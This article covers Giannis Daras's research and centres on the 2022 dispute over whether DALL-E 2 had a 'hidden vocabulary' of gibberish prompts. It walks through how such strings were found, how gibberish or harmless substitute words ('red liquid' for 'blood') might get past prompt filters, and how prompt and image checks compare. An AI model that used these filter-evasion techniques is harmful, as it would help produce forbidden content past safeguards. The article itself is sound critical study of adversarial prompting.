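# Giannis Daras on DALL-E 2's hidden vocabulary, adversarial prompts and training data

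## Daras's early research and how DALL-E 2 turned text into images (to spring 2022)

Giannis Daras is an assistant professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management who researches generative models, machine-learning systems that learn from examples to produce new images, text or other data. He drew attention outside his field in 2022, when he and his doctoral supervisor, Alex Dimakis, reported that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 seemed to link some strings of gibberish to particular things, such as birds. They described this as a security problem in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), and other researchers disputed the claim. Since 2023 Daras has worked mainly on training generative models with noisy, blurred or incomplete data, starting with a method called Ambient Diffusion.

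Daras earned his first degree, in electrical and computer engineering, at the National Technical University of Athens. While there he worked as a machine-learning researcher at ExplosionAI, a language-software company, and in 2018 completed Google Summer of Code, a programme for open-source developers. His first paper on image generation, from November 2019, lists his affiliation as Athens, but by October 2020 he was at the University of Texas at Austin. An early version of his homepage lists two research internships at Google, the second in the summer of 2022, and one at NVIDIA in the fourth year of his doctorate. He received the doctorate in 2024, according to Mayor's *Meet the new faculty members joining MIT Sloan in 2026*. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT under Antonio Torralba and Costis Daskalakis before joining the MIT Sloan faculty in 2026. His faculty profile, MIT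 Sloan's *Giannis Daras*, places him in the Operations Research and Statistics group.

### Making attention cheaper

Image generators of the late 2010s were better at texture than at anatomy, and a common example was a dog with the wrong number of legs. Most of these networks relied on convolution, which combines each part of an image with its near neighbours, so distant parts had little influence on one another. Attention layers addressed this by letting every position use information from every other. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It then takes the inner product of one position's query q with every key k, weights each corresponding value in proportion to e^(q·k), and outputs the weighted average.

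The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of positions. A 128 by 128 grid has 16,384 positions, so a single layer has about 268 million query-key pairs. Doubling the side of the grid multiplies the number of pairs by sixteen.

In *Your Local GAN*, Daras, Odena and colleagues (2019) used a fixed pattern to reduce the number of pairs of positions that attention compares. They split attention into two sparse steps that together still let information from any position reach any other. This needs on the order of N√N pairs for N positions, or about 2.1 million on the 128 by 128 grid. They tested the method on a GAN, or generative adversarial network, in which one network turns random vectors into images while a second learns to tell those images from real ones.

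Earlier sparse patterns suited text, which runs in one dimension. Reading an image row by row puts two vertically adjacent pixels a whole row apart in the sequence. So the team renumbered the pixels by their Manhattan distance (rows plus columns) from the top-left corner, which keeps most neighbours close together. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the full design improved the original model's FID from 18.65 to 15.94. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The new model also reached its best score after 865,000 training steps, compared with more than 1.3 million for the original. Without the renumbering the FID was 17.47, so the renumbering accounted for more than half of the gain.

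The sparse layer produced better images than full attention even though it did less computation. Daras and colleagues attributed this to limited data, since full attention has to learn from examples that most dependencies in an image are local, while the sparse layer has that assumption built in.

A fixed pattern takes no account of what is in the image. SMYRF, the method that Daras, Kitaev and colleagues (2020), in *SMYRF*, presented the following year, chooses the comparisons from the content. In a trained GAN they found that about 98% of keys received a weight below 0.01, which means that most of the 268 million products would contribute almost nothing. The useful pairs are those with large inner products, and the difficulty is to find them without computing them all. The team proved that the best possible grouping is NP-hard to find, and settled for a fast approximation:

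1. Add two coordinates to every query and key, chosen so that a large inner product becomes a short distance.
2. Hash each vector to a single number, with a function that tends to send nearby vectors to nearby numbers.
3. Sort the numbers and cut the list into clusters of equal size, which lets the hardware process them in parallel.
4. Compute ordinary attention inside each cluster.

With 128 clusters, each holding 128 queries and 128 keys, one round of hashing the 16,384 positions requires 128 × 128 × 128 pairs, again about 2.1 million. A single round can put a query and a relevant key in different clusters, so the method repeats the hashing and computes a new set of pairs each time. The published settings required far more computation than this example. When the team trained a GAN with attention on a 128 by 128 grid, they used four rounds and clusters of 2,048, which required half the full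 number of pairs.

SMYRF's main measured saving was a 50% cut in attention memory, achieved when the team put it into BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, without retraining the model. BigGAN kept 98.2% of its Inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied the images are (92.09 against 93.79). Its FID, another measure of image quality, worsened from 11.30 to 12.18. With an eighth of the memory, the Inception score fell to about 82, so users had to choose between saving more memory and keeping image quality. Diffusion models displaced these GANs soon afterwards, and both papers are now of mostly historical interest.

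### Recovering images from incomplete measurements

*Your Local GAN* also dealt with a side problem: given a real image, find the random vector, or latent code, from which a GAN would produce it. That search is a building block for inverse problems, which became Daras's main subject as a doctoral student. An inverse problem is the task of recovering a signal from incomplete or noisy measurements of it. The usual form is

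y = Ax + noise

where x is the unknown image written as a list of n numbers, A is a known matrix describing the measurement, and y is the list of m numbers that the instrument records. If some pixels are missing, A simply picks out the ones that remain. If the image is too small, A averages blocks of pixels.

When m is smaller than n, y is not enough to determine x. There are non-zero images v for which Av = 0, and adding any of them to x does not change the measurements. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million numbers. With a tenth as many measurements, the image can still vary in about 2.8 million dimensions. Nearly all of the images that fit the measurements look like static, so ruling them out requires information beyond y.

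A generative model can do this because it has learned what images of a certain kind look like. Dimakis and three colleagues had proposed the basic method in 2017. It takes a trained generator G, which turns a latent code z into an image, and adjusts z until AG(z) is close to y. The result is always an image that G can produce. This is also the method's weakness, because G may not be able to produce a particular real person's face.

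Daras, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediate Layer Optimization for Inverse Problems using Deep Generative Models*, gradually extended that reach. Their method begins with the 2017 search for z, then passes z through the first layers of the generator and adjusts the intermediate vector that comes out. This allows images that no z would give. An unrestricted search would fit the measurements with unrealistic pictures, so the method keeps the total change to the vector under a small limit, finds the nearest vector that the earlier layers can produce, and repeats this deeper in the network. On a few celebrity portraits with missing pixels, the reconstruction error was about half that of earlier methods when at least 5% of the pixels were visible.

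Daras, Dimakis, Daskalakis and Yuval Dagan returned to the method in *Score-Guided Intermediate Layer Optimization* (2022). They reported artifacts and unnatural colours in some of the earlier results, and replaced the fixed limit with a learned model of what the intermediate vectors should look like. *Integrating Intermediate Layer Optimization and Projected Gradient Descent for Solving Inverse Problems* (2025) extends the idea from GANs to diffusion models.

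Another way to choose among the images that fit is to draw one at random in proportion to how probable it is given y. Statisticians call this posterior sampling. In *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors* (2021), Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues, including Daras, applied it to magnetic resonance imaging, where fewer measurements mean a shorter scan. Their procedure starts from random noise and improves it in many small steps. Each step moves the image towards scans that are more probable under the trained network and towards agreement with the measurements, then adds a little noise.

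The team also proved that if any algorithm can get within a distance ε of the true image with probability 1 − δ, then a posterior sample is within 2ε of it with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This holds because, once y is known, the true image and the sample are two draws from the same distribution. Each lies within ε of the algorithm's answer except with probability δ, so the two lie within 2ε of each other except with probability at most 2δ. The proof assumes that the model has learned the right distribution.

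Jalal and colleagues trained their network on 14,539 image slices from brain scans, then deliberately tested it on knees and abdomens, which it had not seen in training. It still produced good images. One of the strongest competing methods, trained on the same brain scans, did badly on abdomens, though another competitor held up well there. Their network took 16 minutes to reconstruct a high-resolution brain scan, while the competitors took seconds. The team simulated the fast scans by deleting measurements from complete ones, and wrote that clinical use would need a more detailed study.

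### From caption to picture in DALL-E 2

The MRI network was closely related to diffusion models, the kind of generator behind DALL-E 2. In training, a diffusion model receives images with added noise and learns to predict the noise so that a program can subtract it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The scanner's measurements guided this process in the MRI work, whereas DALL-E 2 uses a prompt, the text a user writes to tell a model what to produce.

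To turn a text prompt into numbers that could guide image generation, DALL-E 2 used CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks, one for text and one for images. The text network receives tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed list of 49,152. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds such a list by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often. Common words end up as one token, while rare or invented words are split into several shorter pieces. Because the smallest pieces are always available, any string can be encoded.

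The text network converts the tokens into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the whole text. The image network does the same for a picture. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each batch contained 32,768 pairs, so there were about a billion ways to match one caption with one image, of which only 32,768 were right. Training pushed the embeddings of the right pairs to point in similar directions and those of the wrong pairs apart. A photograph of a bird and the words "a photo of a bird" therefore get similar vectors. A string that nobody uses as a caption also gets a vector, although the training procedure doesn't specify where it should point.

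Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, set out the rest of the design in April 2022. The path from caption to picture runs as follows:

1. CLIP's text network turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. A model called the prior, itself a diffusion model, takes the caption and its embedding and generates an image embedding, the vector that CLIP might give to a fitting picture. It makes two candidates and keeps the one that agrees better with the text embedding.
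3. A second diffusion model, the decoder, starts from noise and produces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels that matches the image embedding.
4. Two further diffusion models enlarge the picture, to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

The prior improved results in a test with smaller models, even though CLIP already places text and images in one space. Feeding text embeddings straight to the decoder gave an FID of 16.55, compared with 7.99 with the prior (lower is better).

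With this design, DALL-E 2 draws objects and styles well but spells badly. When asked for a sign that says "deep learning", it produced signs with garbled lettering. Ramesh and colleagues offered two reasons. First, a CLIP embedding may record that a picture contains a sign with writing on it without recording the exact letters. Second, BPE turns a common word in the caption into one numbered token that doesn't indicate its spelling, so the model can learn to draw the word only from training images that show it written out. Daras and Dimakis took their gibberish from the resulting lettering, which resembles writing in general.

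The same design meant that DALL-E 2 could produce a picture for any string. OpenAI could put a filter in front of the model to block forbidden words, but no step inside the model can return "unknown". BPE splits whatever text it receives, the text network returns a vector, the prior turns that into an image embedding, and the decoder is trained to turn such embeddings into convincing pictures. The model also doesn't have to settle on one meaning for a word. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, contrast this with machine translation, where the system must pick a word. An image model given "bat" can draw the animal and the baseball bat together.

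A clear picture of a bird from a nonsense prompt is therefore weak evidence that the nonsense means "bird". Several similar pictures are better evidence, but still weaker than they may seem. The text embedding depends only on the prompt, and chance enters later, in the prior and the decoder. Pictures made from the same string all start from the same vector, so some resemblance is to be expected even if that vector's position is accidental. Daras and Dimakis conjectured more specifically that the vector for their bird string lay close to the vector for "bird". To work as a word, the string must also keep its effect when other words surround it, even though the text network computes the embedding from the whole prompt at once.

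## The claim that gibberish had meaning for DALL-E 2, and the dispute over it (May and June 2022)

On 31 May 2022, about two months after OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, Daras opened a Twitter thread with "DALLE-2 has a secret language." He wrote that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" meant birds and that "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" meant bugs or pests. He added that joining the two with "eating" gave pictures of birds eating bugs. The thread linked to a short paper he had written with Dimakis.

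Critics responded the same day, and Daras and Dimakis made some concessions. The 1 June version of the paper had a new title, with "hidden vocabulary" in place of the thread's "secret language", and a new section on limitations. In it they thanked Ludwig Schmidt, Rachael Tatman and other Twitter users for their comments. "Vocabulary" is a weaker claim because it requires only that certain strings go with certain subjects, whereas a language also needs rules for combining them. Daras and Dimakis still write of "the DALLE-2 language" on the paper's web page.

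Few people could check these claims because DALL-E 2 was in a closed test. OpenAI was aiming to admit 1,000 new users a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary*. Daras and Dimakis could see their prompts and the resulting images, but not the embeddings in between. Aaron Snoswell, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, warned in The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* that people who shared DALL-E 2 images had usually picked them from a larger batch.

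### From subtitles back to prompts

The procedure needs no special tools:

1. Pick a concept, such as vegetables, and ask for a picture with writing about it. The authors' main example was "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." They also suggested asking for a book with the word on it, or for the word written in ten languages.
2. Read the garbled text in the picture by eye and type it out.
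3. Enter part of that text, alone, as a new prompt.
4. See whether the new pictures have a subject in common.

"Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" came from the farmers' subtitles. The bug string came from repeating the farmers prompt, and a fourth string came from a picture of two whales talking about food.

| String | Picture it came from | What it produced | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
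| Vicootes | Farmers | Vegetables, often in dishes | No count |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Farmers | Birds, sometimes flying insects | "Much more robust" than the bug string |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Farmers, second attempt | Bugs and pests | About half the images; the rest mostly other animals |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Whales | Seafood | No count |

Transcribing the text takes some guesswork because the letters are distorted. Daras's thread gave the whale string as "Wa ch zod rea", while the paper has an extra word in the middle and the comment "or at least something close to that". The web page also has "vesrreaitars" in one place and "vesrreaitais" in others. That may be a typing error, but if both spellings really produced images of birds, the exact letters can't matter much.

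The last step is even more open to interpretation. The farmers prompt was supposed to reveal a word for vegetables, and one of its two strings did produce images of vegetables. The other produced birds, and Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfere with their crops. But images of tractors, soil or rain would have suited two farmers just as well. The whales were talking about food, so fish, plankton or a laid table could have passed as a match.

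Daras and Dimakis ran two further tests. The first tested whether the gibberish strings could be combined in one prompt. With "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", some but not all of the images showed birds eating bugs. The second string may have contributed nothing, because the prompt contains the English word "eating" and insects are an obvious thing for a bird to eat. Replacing that string with other gibberish would have shown whether it mattered.

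In the second test, the authors varied the style, asking for the bird string as a painting, a cartoon, a 3-D rendering and line art. According to AI-SCHOLAR's *DALLE-2 Gets Its Own Language!*, the 3-D rendering and line art showed flying insects instead of birds. The authors concluded that the string stood for "something that flies". That meaning fits all four pictures, but they adopted it only after "birds" had failed to fit two of them.

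When asked for an image of the word "airplane", DALL-E 2 often drew gibberish. The paper also claims that this gibberish, used as a prompt, frequently produced images of aeroplanes, but it includes neither the strings nor the images.

Daras and Dimakis acknowledged in the limitations section that the method often failed. Some of the text that DALL-E 2 drew produced random images when used as a prompt, and finding robust strings was "challenging and requires a lot of experimentation". They had tried various prompts, selected parts of the resulting text and tested those for consistency. They didn't say how many strings they had discarded, which makes it hard to judge the few they kept.

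### Hilton's tests and the question of chance

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst with access to DALL-E 2, posted the most detailed rebuttal. When he added ordinary words to the gibberish, the subject of the images changed. The bug string gave sea creatures and rocks when he added "3D render", according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*, and grandmothers when he added "cartoons", according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. If the string meant "bug", the images should still have shown bugs, since a 3D render of a beetle still shows a beetle. Hilton's best guess was "random chance", though he allowed that the bird string looked a little like the scientific name of a species and that it was "definitely weird" for it to give birds every time.

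Daras replied in a second thread on 3 June. He wrote that the vocabulary worked in "easy and sometimes neutral prompts but not in hard ones", and that "vicootes" meant vegetables in some contexts but not others. He suggested that these strings might leave the generator with low confidence, so that a small change pushed it in a random direction. According to HotHardware, he added that an adversarial prompt doesn't have to work every time, and that unpredictable behaviour in even one case in ten would be a serious security problem.

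Daras's concession about hard contexts brought his position closer to Hilton's than the tone of their exchange suggests. The distinction between easy and hard contexts is of little use unless people can tell them apart before seeing the pictures.

How much a string proves when it works only some of the time depends on how often any gibberish would give the same subject. Daras and Dimakis didn't report that rate, so the figures here are only illustrative. Take an imaginary string that shows its subject in 4 of 10 images. If a fraction p of images made from gibberish show the subject by accident, and each image is an independent draw, the chance of at least 4 hits in 10 is

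1 − [(1−p)¹⁰ + 10p(1−p)⁹ + 45p²(1−p)⁸ + 120p³(1−p)⁷]

where the four terms in the brackets are the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 hits. With p at 5%, the result is about 0.1%, and 4 hits would be good evidence that the string was special. With p at 20%, it is about 12%. Someone who tried 50 meaningless strings would then expect about six of them to pass.

For a narrow subject such as aeroplanes, 5% may be too high, but for "some kind of animal" even 20% could be too low, because most of the bug string's non-bug images showed other animals. Choosing the subject after seeing the pictures further raises the odds of a false find. Suppose ten subjects would each have counted as a success, and each turns up in 5% of images. The chance that a given string seems to match at least one of them rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and testing 50 strings would produce a false find about half the time.

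The bird string produced birds in all ten images. Even if each image had an independent 20% chance of showing a bird, that would happen by accident only about once in ten million tries. But the images aren't independent, because all ten start from the same text embedding.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that one gibberish string in 20 always gives birds and the others never do. Birds then appear in 5% of all images, as before, but the chance that a given string gives birds ten times out of ten is also 5%, so 50 strings would yield two or three that always give birds. We can learn a lot about one string from ten images, but we have to try many strings to learn how unusual it is. Hilton's "random chance" therefore can't mean luck from one image to the next in the case of the bird string, but it could still mean that the string happened to be one that consistently gives birds.

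### Latin bird names

A more specific explanation for the birds soon appeared. "Apoploe" looks like the beginnings of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of the swift and weaver families, run together. DALL-E 2 processed text in pieces called tokens, and Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, later noted that the string shares its initial tokens with both names. Daras and Dimakis had wondered whether their strings were misspelled words from other languages, but wrote that they had found no examples.

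On 3 June, Rapha Gontijo Lopes, a research scientist at Google Brain, tried the reverse by inventing a gibberish prompt to produce fish. He based the prompt, "placoactin knunfidg", on the scientific names of two groups of fish, Actinopterygii and Placodermi. In a tweet reproduced by ScienceAlert, he said it consistently produced fish, but he gave no count. He called the secret language "mostly tokenizer effects". His test is stronger evidence than an explanation made up after seeing the images, because he chose the subject first.

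The explanation depends on how the model divides the string. Shoemaker (2024), in *Verkettete Textualität*, also attributes the effect to joined word pieces, but divides the bird string with the tokenizer of GPT-3, a text model from OpenAI. The result is "A", "pop", "loe" and six other fragments, none of which looks like part of a bird's name. Only the pieces that CLIP's text network received could have influenced DALL-E 2.

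The explanation is also harder to extend to the bug string. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* reports a suggestion from Twitter that the string's pieces appeared with bugs half the time in the training data and with other animals the rest of the time. That would match the results, but it was a guess made to fit them.

Snoswell thought the token explanation plausible but incomplete, partly because removing single letters from the gibberish seemed to change the images in very specific ways. That objection is weaker than it seems, since removing one letter can change how BPE divides the rest of the word. He also noted that the gibberish words didn't reliably combine, which is stronger evidence against a hidden language than against the token explanation.

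### Did it matter that DALL-E 2 had drawn the strings?

Word pieces could explain why a string produces pictures of birds, but not why that string should appear in a picture of farmers, which was the more surprising half of the claim. Daras and Dimakis held that the text drawn in an image was "not random" and often matched the caption used to generate it. Without that link, there is no hidden vocabulary for the procedure to discover.

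The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach disputed this link on the first day. The bird result was "not a hoax", Bach (2022) wrote, but its connection to the drawn text was "spurious". In his account, DALL-E 2 assembles letters without being able to spell, so the text it draws resembles what the prompt asked for but differs each time. A stable vocabulary would produce the same word for vegetables every time. The strings are in effect random, but a random string can still point to a stable region of the embedding space and so produce similar pictures each time.

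Bach wrongly described DALL-E 2's generator as climbing towards the image that best matches the text. The error does not affect the argument, which assumes only that every string gets a vector and that nearby vectors give similar pictures.

Hilton's attempt to repeat the whale example supports Bach. His first few pictures had no legible text, and the first legible text he got read "Evve waeles". Felton (2022), in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, quotes him as saying that this was either nonsense or "a corruption of the word 'whales'", and that Daras "got lucky" with a string that happened to give food. If it was a corruption, drawn text can be related to its caption because the model misspells a word from the prompt, and the misspelling is close enough to the original to work as a prompt. "Vicootes" could be a mangled "vegetables", though the resemblance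 is slight. This explanation doesn't work for the bird string, because the caption never mentioned birds.

Tatman, a language technology educator, thought the paper usefully showed how readily people see things as language, according to Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language*. The article opens with the story that Facebook shut down an AI system in 2017 for using a secret language. Shoemaker groups the DALL-E 2 claim with that story and an earlier one about Google Translate in 2016.

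Daras's defence that the strings work in easy prompts doesn't answer Bach, because on Bach's account random strings could do the same. Only a comparison could settle the dispute. It could use 50 strings that DALL-E 2 drew for captions about vegetables, 50 that it drew for unrelated captions, and 50 made of random letters with similar lengths. People who didn't know where the strings came from would look at ten images made from each string and mark the ones that show vegetables. If the first group did clearly better than the second, the drawn text would carry some information about its caption. Telling a hidden word from a misspelling would then require adding deliberate misspellings of "vegetables" to the test. If all three original groups scored alike, Bach would be right, and it wouldn't matter that DALL-E 2 had drawn some of the strings.

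The paper contains none of these comparisons. Daras and Dimakis also didn't fix the number of images or the subject in advance, or have anyone judge the pictures without knowing the prompt. These omissions are forgivable in what they called "a very preliminary study" of a model that had been available to a few testers for only weeks. But they mean that only a handful of chosen examples support the link to the drawn text, and the strongest result, the birds, has a plausible explanation that doesn't need the link.

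The paper later went to a workshop on score-based methods, the family of techniques that includes diffusion models. NeurIPS (2022), a leading machine-learning conference, held the workshop on 2 December. Daras and Dimakis's abstract on the conference site is the one from June, and it doesn't mention the bird-name explanation.

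## What later evidence says about the cause and the security risk (June 2022 to 2026)

Daras and Dimakis gave two reasons for calling their finding a security problem. The first was that gibberish might get past a prompt filter, which blocks requests whose text breaks a service's rules. The second, which they considered more important, was that a system that behaves "in wildly unpredictable ways" deserves less trust, even if it does so rarely and only when someone types nonsense.

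### Could gibberish beat a filter?

A filter that searches for forbidden words won't find any in "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Such a string also doesn't have to work every time, as Daras pointed out in the reply that HotHardware quoted. If a string produces a forbidden picture in one image out of ten, and each image is an independent draw, someone who requests ten images has a 65% chance of getting at least one, and someone who requests 22 has a 90% chance. Repeated attempts do carry some risk of discovery. OpenAI says on its product page, *DALL·E 2*, that it uses automated and human monitoring as well as filters on prompts and uploaded images.

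Finding such a string is harder. Daras and Dimakis reported none for a subject that OpenAI prohibited. Their procedure is also poorly suited to finding one, because it starts with a prompt that names the subject, which a filter would block. An attacker would have to prompt for permitted subjects and hope that a string for the forbidden one appeared, as a string for birds did in an image of farmers talking about vegetables.

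Daras's "one in ten" is therefore an incomplete measure of the security risk, because it describes only how often a string works once someone has it. Daras and Dimakis did not estimate how many strings an attacker would have to try before finding one for a chosen forbidden subject.

Raphaël Millière, then at Columbia University, made a similar assessment in August 2022. He wrote that most of the gibberish DALL-E 2 drew had no reliable link to any subject, so the procedure was "not a particularly concerning risk" for misuse. He also thought the name "hidden vocabulary" might be misleading, since the way BPE splits text into tokens could explain part or all of the effect. He noted that even the bird string might be less robust than the English word "bird".

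His reassurance applied only to this procedure. Later studies, including *MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, January 2026), found made-up words that did get past filters. Daras and Dimakis were right that a text filter can miss a word that looks meaningless, but their own strings didn't show this.

### Does odd behaviour on nonsense matter?

In June 2022, Aaron Snoswell wrote in The Conversation that DALL-E 2 "probably" had no secret language. But he worried that a model that interprets gibberish in unintended ways might do the same with meaningful words. This argument about trust applies whether or not gibberish prompts can produce images of forbidden subjects.

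The gibberish strings are poor evidence that DALL-E 2 often misread ordinary prompts. Someone who types "Vicootes" has no correct picture in mind, so a dish of vegetables isn't a mistake in the way it would be for the prompt "a bird". Frequent misreadings of ordinary prompts would matter a great deal, because nearly all prompts consist of real words. A researcher would have to test such prompts to learn how often DALL-E 2 misread them.

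Snoswell also mentioned short nonsense phrases that could make some language models produce racist text, which is harmful whatever the prompt meant. A picture of a bird is harmless, so the DALL-E 2 strings support the more modest conclusion that a developer who tests a model only with sensible prompts won't find out how it responds to nonsense.

### Checking the picture as well as the prompt

Millière considered blocking gibberish by rejecting every prompt with a word that isn't in a large multilingual dictionary, but pointed out that this would also block proper names and typing errors. He also suggested having a classifier examine the finished picture. That check doesn't depend on what the prompt meant, or whether it meant anything.

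Ordinary words give developers the same reason to check the generated pictures. Testers of early versions of DALL-E 3, DALL-E 2's successor, found that harmless words could stand in for restricted ones, such as "red liquid" for "blood". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes this as a weakness of classifiers that check the input. Checking prompts against a dictionary wouldn't catch the substitution, because "red" and "liquid" are both in it.

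OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for how much each check contributes. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them did. The company then counted how many of the 685 each check would have stopped:

| Result | Images | Share of the 685 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught it | 529 | 77.2% |
| Image check caught it | 598 | 87.3% |
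| At least one check caught it | 658 | 96.1% |
| Neither check caught it | 27 | 3.9% |

The image check caught 129 images that the prompt check missed, and the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed. If their misses were independent, about 20 images would have escaped both. The actual number was 27, so their misses overlap only a little, and using both checks catches more images than using either alone.

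The prompt check did worse in the model's "thinking" mode, which adds reasoning and web search before image generation. It caught only 47.8% of the forbidden images, and the two checks together caught 87.5%. But forbidden images were rarer in this mode, at 6.7% of the total compared with 22.0%, because OpenAI had trained it to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures.

For the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts for one model and 1.41% for the other still led to an unsafe image that no check blocked. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for these tests, so the rates don't apply to everyday use, and it gives no separate figure for made-up words. But a string like those of 2022 would now have to produce a forbidden image that the image check also failed to recognise.

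### Testing invented words

Daras and Dimakis suspected that CLIP's text network caused DALL-E 2's hidden vocabulary, and wondered whether Google's Imagen, which read prompts with a language model instead of CLIP, had a similar one. But they hadn't compared their strings with other gibberish.

In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) made such a comparison using Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available diffusion model that also reads prompts with a CLIP text network. The study was inspired by "Crungus", a nonsense word that internet users noticed in 2022 because image generators kept drawing a similar creature for it. Fraser suspected that English sound clusters were responsible. Many words beginning with "gl", for example, relate to light, such as "glow", "gleam" and "glitter".

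Fraser combined clusters of this kind into 200 invented words and compared them with 100 random but pronounceable strings, 50 unpronounceable strings of consonants, and four words already known to give consistent pictures, including "Crungus". Stable Diffusion generated 16 images for each word or string, 5,664 in all.

To measure consistency, Fraser used CLIP's image network to find each image's closest match among the others in the collection. A word's score, called Purity@1, is the share of its 16 images whose closest match came from the same word. Random matching would give an average score of about 0.003, because only 15 of the other 5,663 images come from the same word.

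| Group | Number of words | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 |

For the median sound-cluster word, 5 of 16 images had their closest match within the set, compared with 1 of 16 for the median random pronounceable string. The means differ by 0.55 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a moderate effect with a lot of overlap between the groups. The two control groups didn't differ significantly, so being pronounceable made no clear difference by itself.

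The consonant strings are the most useful group for judging the 2022 claim. At least half of them scored zero, but one, "wtxmtb", had a perfect score of 1. Fraser attributed this to coincidence, and the result also fits Bach's account of the 2022 strings. Someone who tried 50 such strings and reported only "wtxmtb" could make it look like a word. The perfect score shows that even a small batch of gibberish can include a string that produces very consistent images, though it doesn't show that people would recognise a subject in them.

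The evidence for sound clusters is weaker than the averages suggest. The invented words were longer than the pronounceable controls, with five to nine letters rather than three to five, although Fraser wrote that the clusters were the only systematic difference between them. The extra length left more room for pieces of real words, which clearly mattered among the seven invented words that scored 1. Fraser traced four of them to existing words or names, including "skogum", which produced images of forests and contains the Swedish word for forest.

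That left "snudgeoid", which produced robots, "crashax", which produced off-road vehicles, and "broomix", which produced a cartoon character. But Fraser had excluded "crashor" because "crash" is an English word, and the same rule would exclude "crashax" and "broomix", leaving only "snudgeoid".

Fraser tested one model and had no human raters. CLIP both helped steer the images and judged their similarity. The explanations of what each cluster contributed came after the pictures, as did the 2022 suggestion that the farmers were interested in birds. The experiment best supports the general idea behind the bird-name explanation, that familiar fragments can make an invented word give consistent pictures. It provides no support for the claim that text drawn in images reveals such words, because Fraser didn't use any such text to make the test strings.

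### Scrambled sentences and language models

Language models can also recover meaning from text that people can hardly read. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to turn ordinary passages into jumbles of words, code fragments and punctuation from which models could still reconstruct the original. Five models not used in the search, including GPT-4o, then answered questions about the passages. When the passages described invented things, the models averaged 80% correct on the jumbled versions and 98% on the originals. On simple arithmetic problems, they averaged 54% on the jumbled versions and 88% on the originals. When the researchers only shuffled the words and added special characters, the scores were much lower, at 54% for the passages about invented things and 27% for the arithmetic problems.

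To find out how this worked, the team removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's internal vector changed. Tokens from the original passage generally mattered most, so the model relied on keywords and largely ignored the noise. The keywords were often in the wrong order, but as the model processed the question that followed, its representation of the jumbled text moved closer to that of the original. This suggests that the model used the question to connect the words correctly.

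There are large differences between the DALL-E 2 strings and those studied by Duan and colleagues, who started from real sentences and ended with strings that kept many of the original words. When they kept those words out of the search, the results were considerably worse. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" contains no English word for a bird, and nobody had optimised it to carry that meaning. A relevant question as context helped the language models, while adding ordinary words to the DALL-E 2 strings often changed the subject of the picture. The only similarity is that a model can respond to familiar pieces inside an unfamiliar string.

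### After DALL-E 2

Most researchers can no longer test the 2022 strings on DALL-E 2. OpenAI announced on 14 November 2025 that it would withdraw the model from its API, which lets other people's software use its models, and did so on 12 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a model is no longer accessible after its shutdown date, although the company can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a customer. OpenAI never released DALL-E 2's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it independently.

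Researchers can still study how CLIP's tokenizer divides the strings, and they can run the missing comparisons on open models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. But that model learned from different images and has no equivalent of DALL-E 2's prior, the step that turned a text embedding into an image embedding. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" did not produce birds in Stable Diffusion, it might still have done so in DALL-E 2. If it did produce birds, that would show the effect can occur in another model, but not whether the text in the farmers' picture was related to its caption.

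Newer image models also produce less gibberish to test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) already described the company's image generator as "reliably incorporating text into images". TechCrunch's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with text generation and thinking* (2026) named text accuracy as that model's most significant improvement. The reporter who tried it for *OpenAI Beefs Up ChatGPT's Image Generation Model* got good results in English but not in Chinese. ChatGPT described much of the Chinese lettering in one picture as fake or "semi-gibberish". Repeating the 2022 procedure on that model would probably yield more gibberish to test in Chinese than in English.

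## Training on corrupted data and building open datasets (2023 to 2026)

The MRI network that Daras worked on in 2021 repaired incomplete scans but was trained on complete ones. In some fields, complete examples are hard to get or don't exist. For instance, long MRI scans are uncomfortable for patients, and no telescope can take a full measurement of a black hole. From 2023, Daras worked on training diffusion models directly on damaged data.

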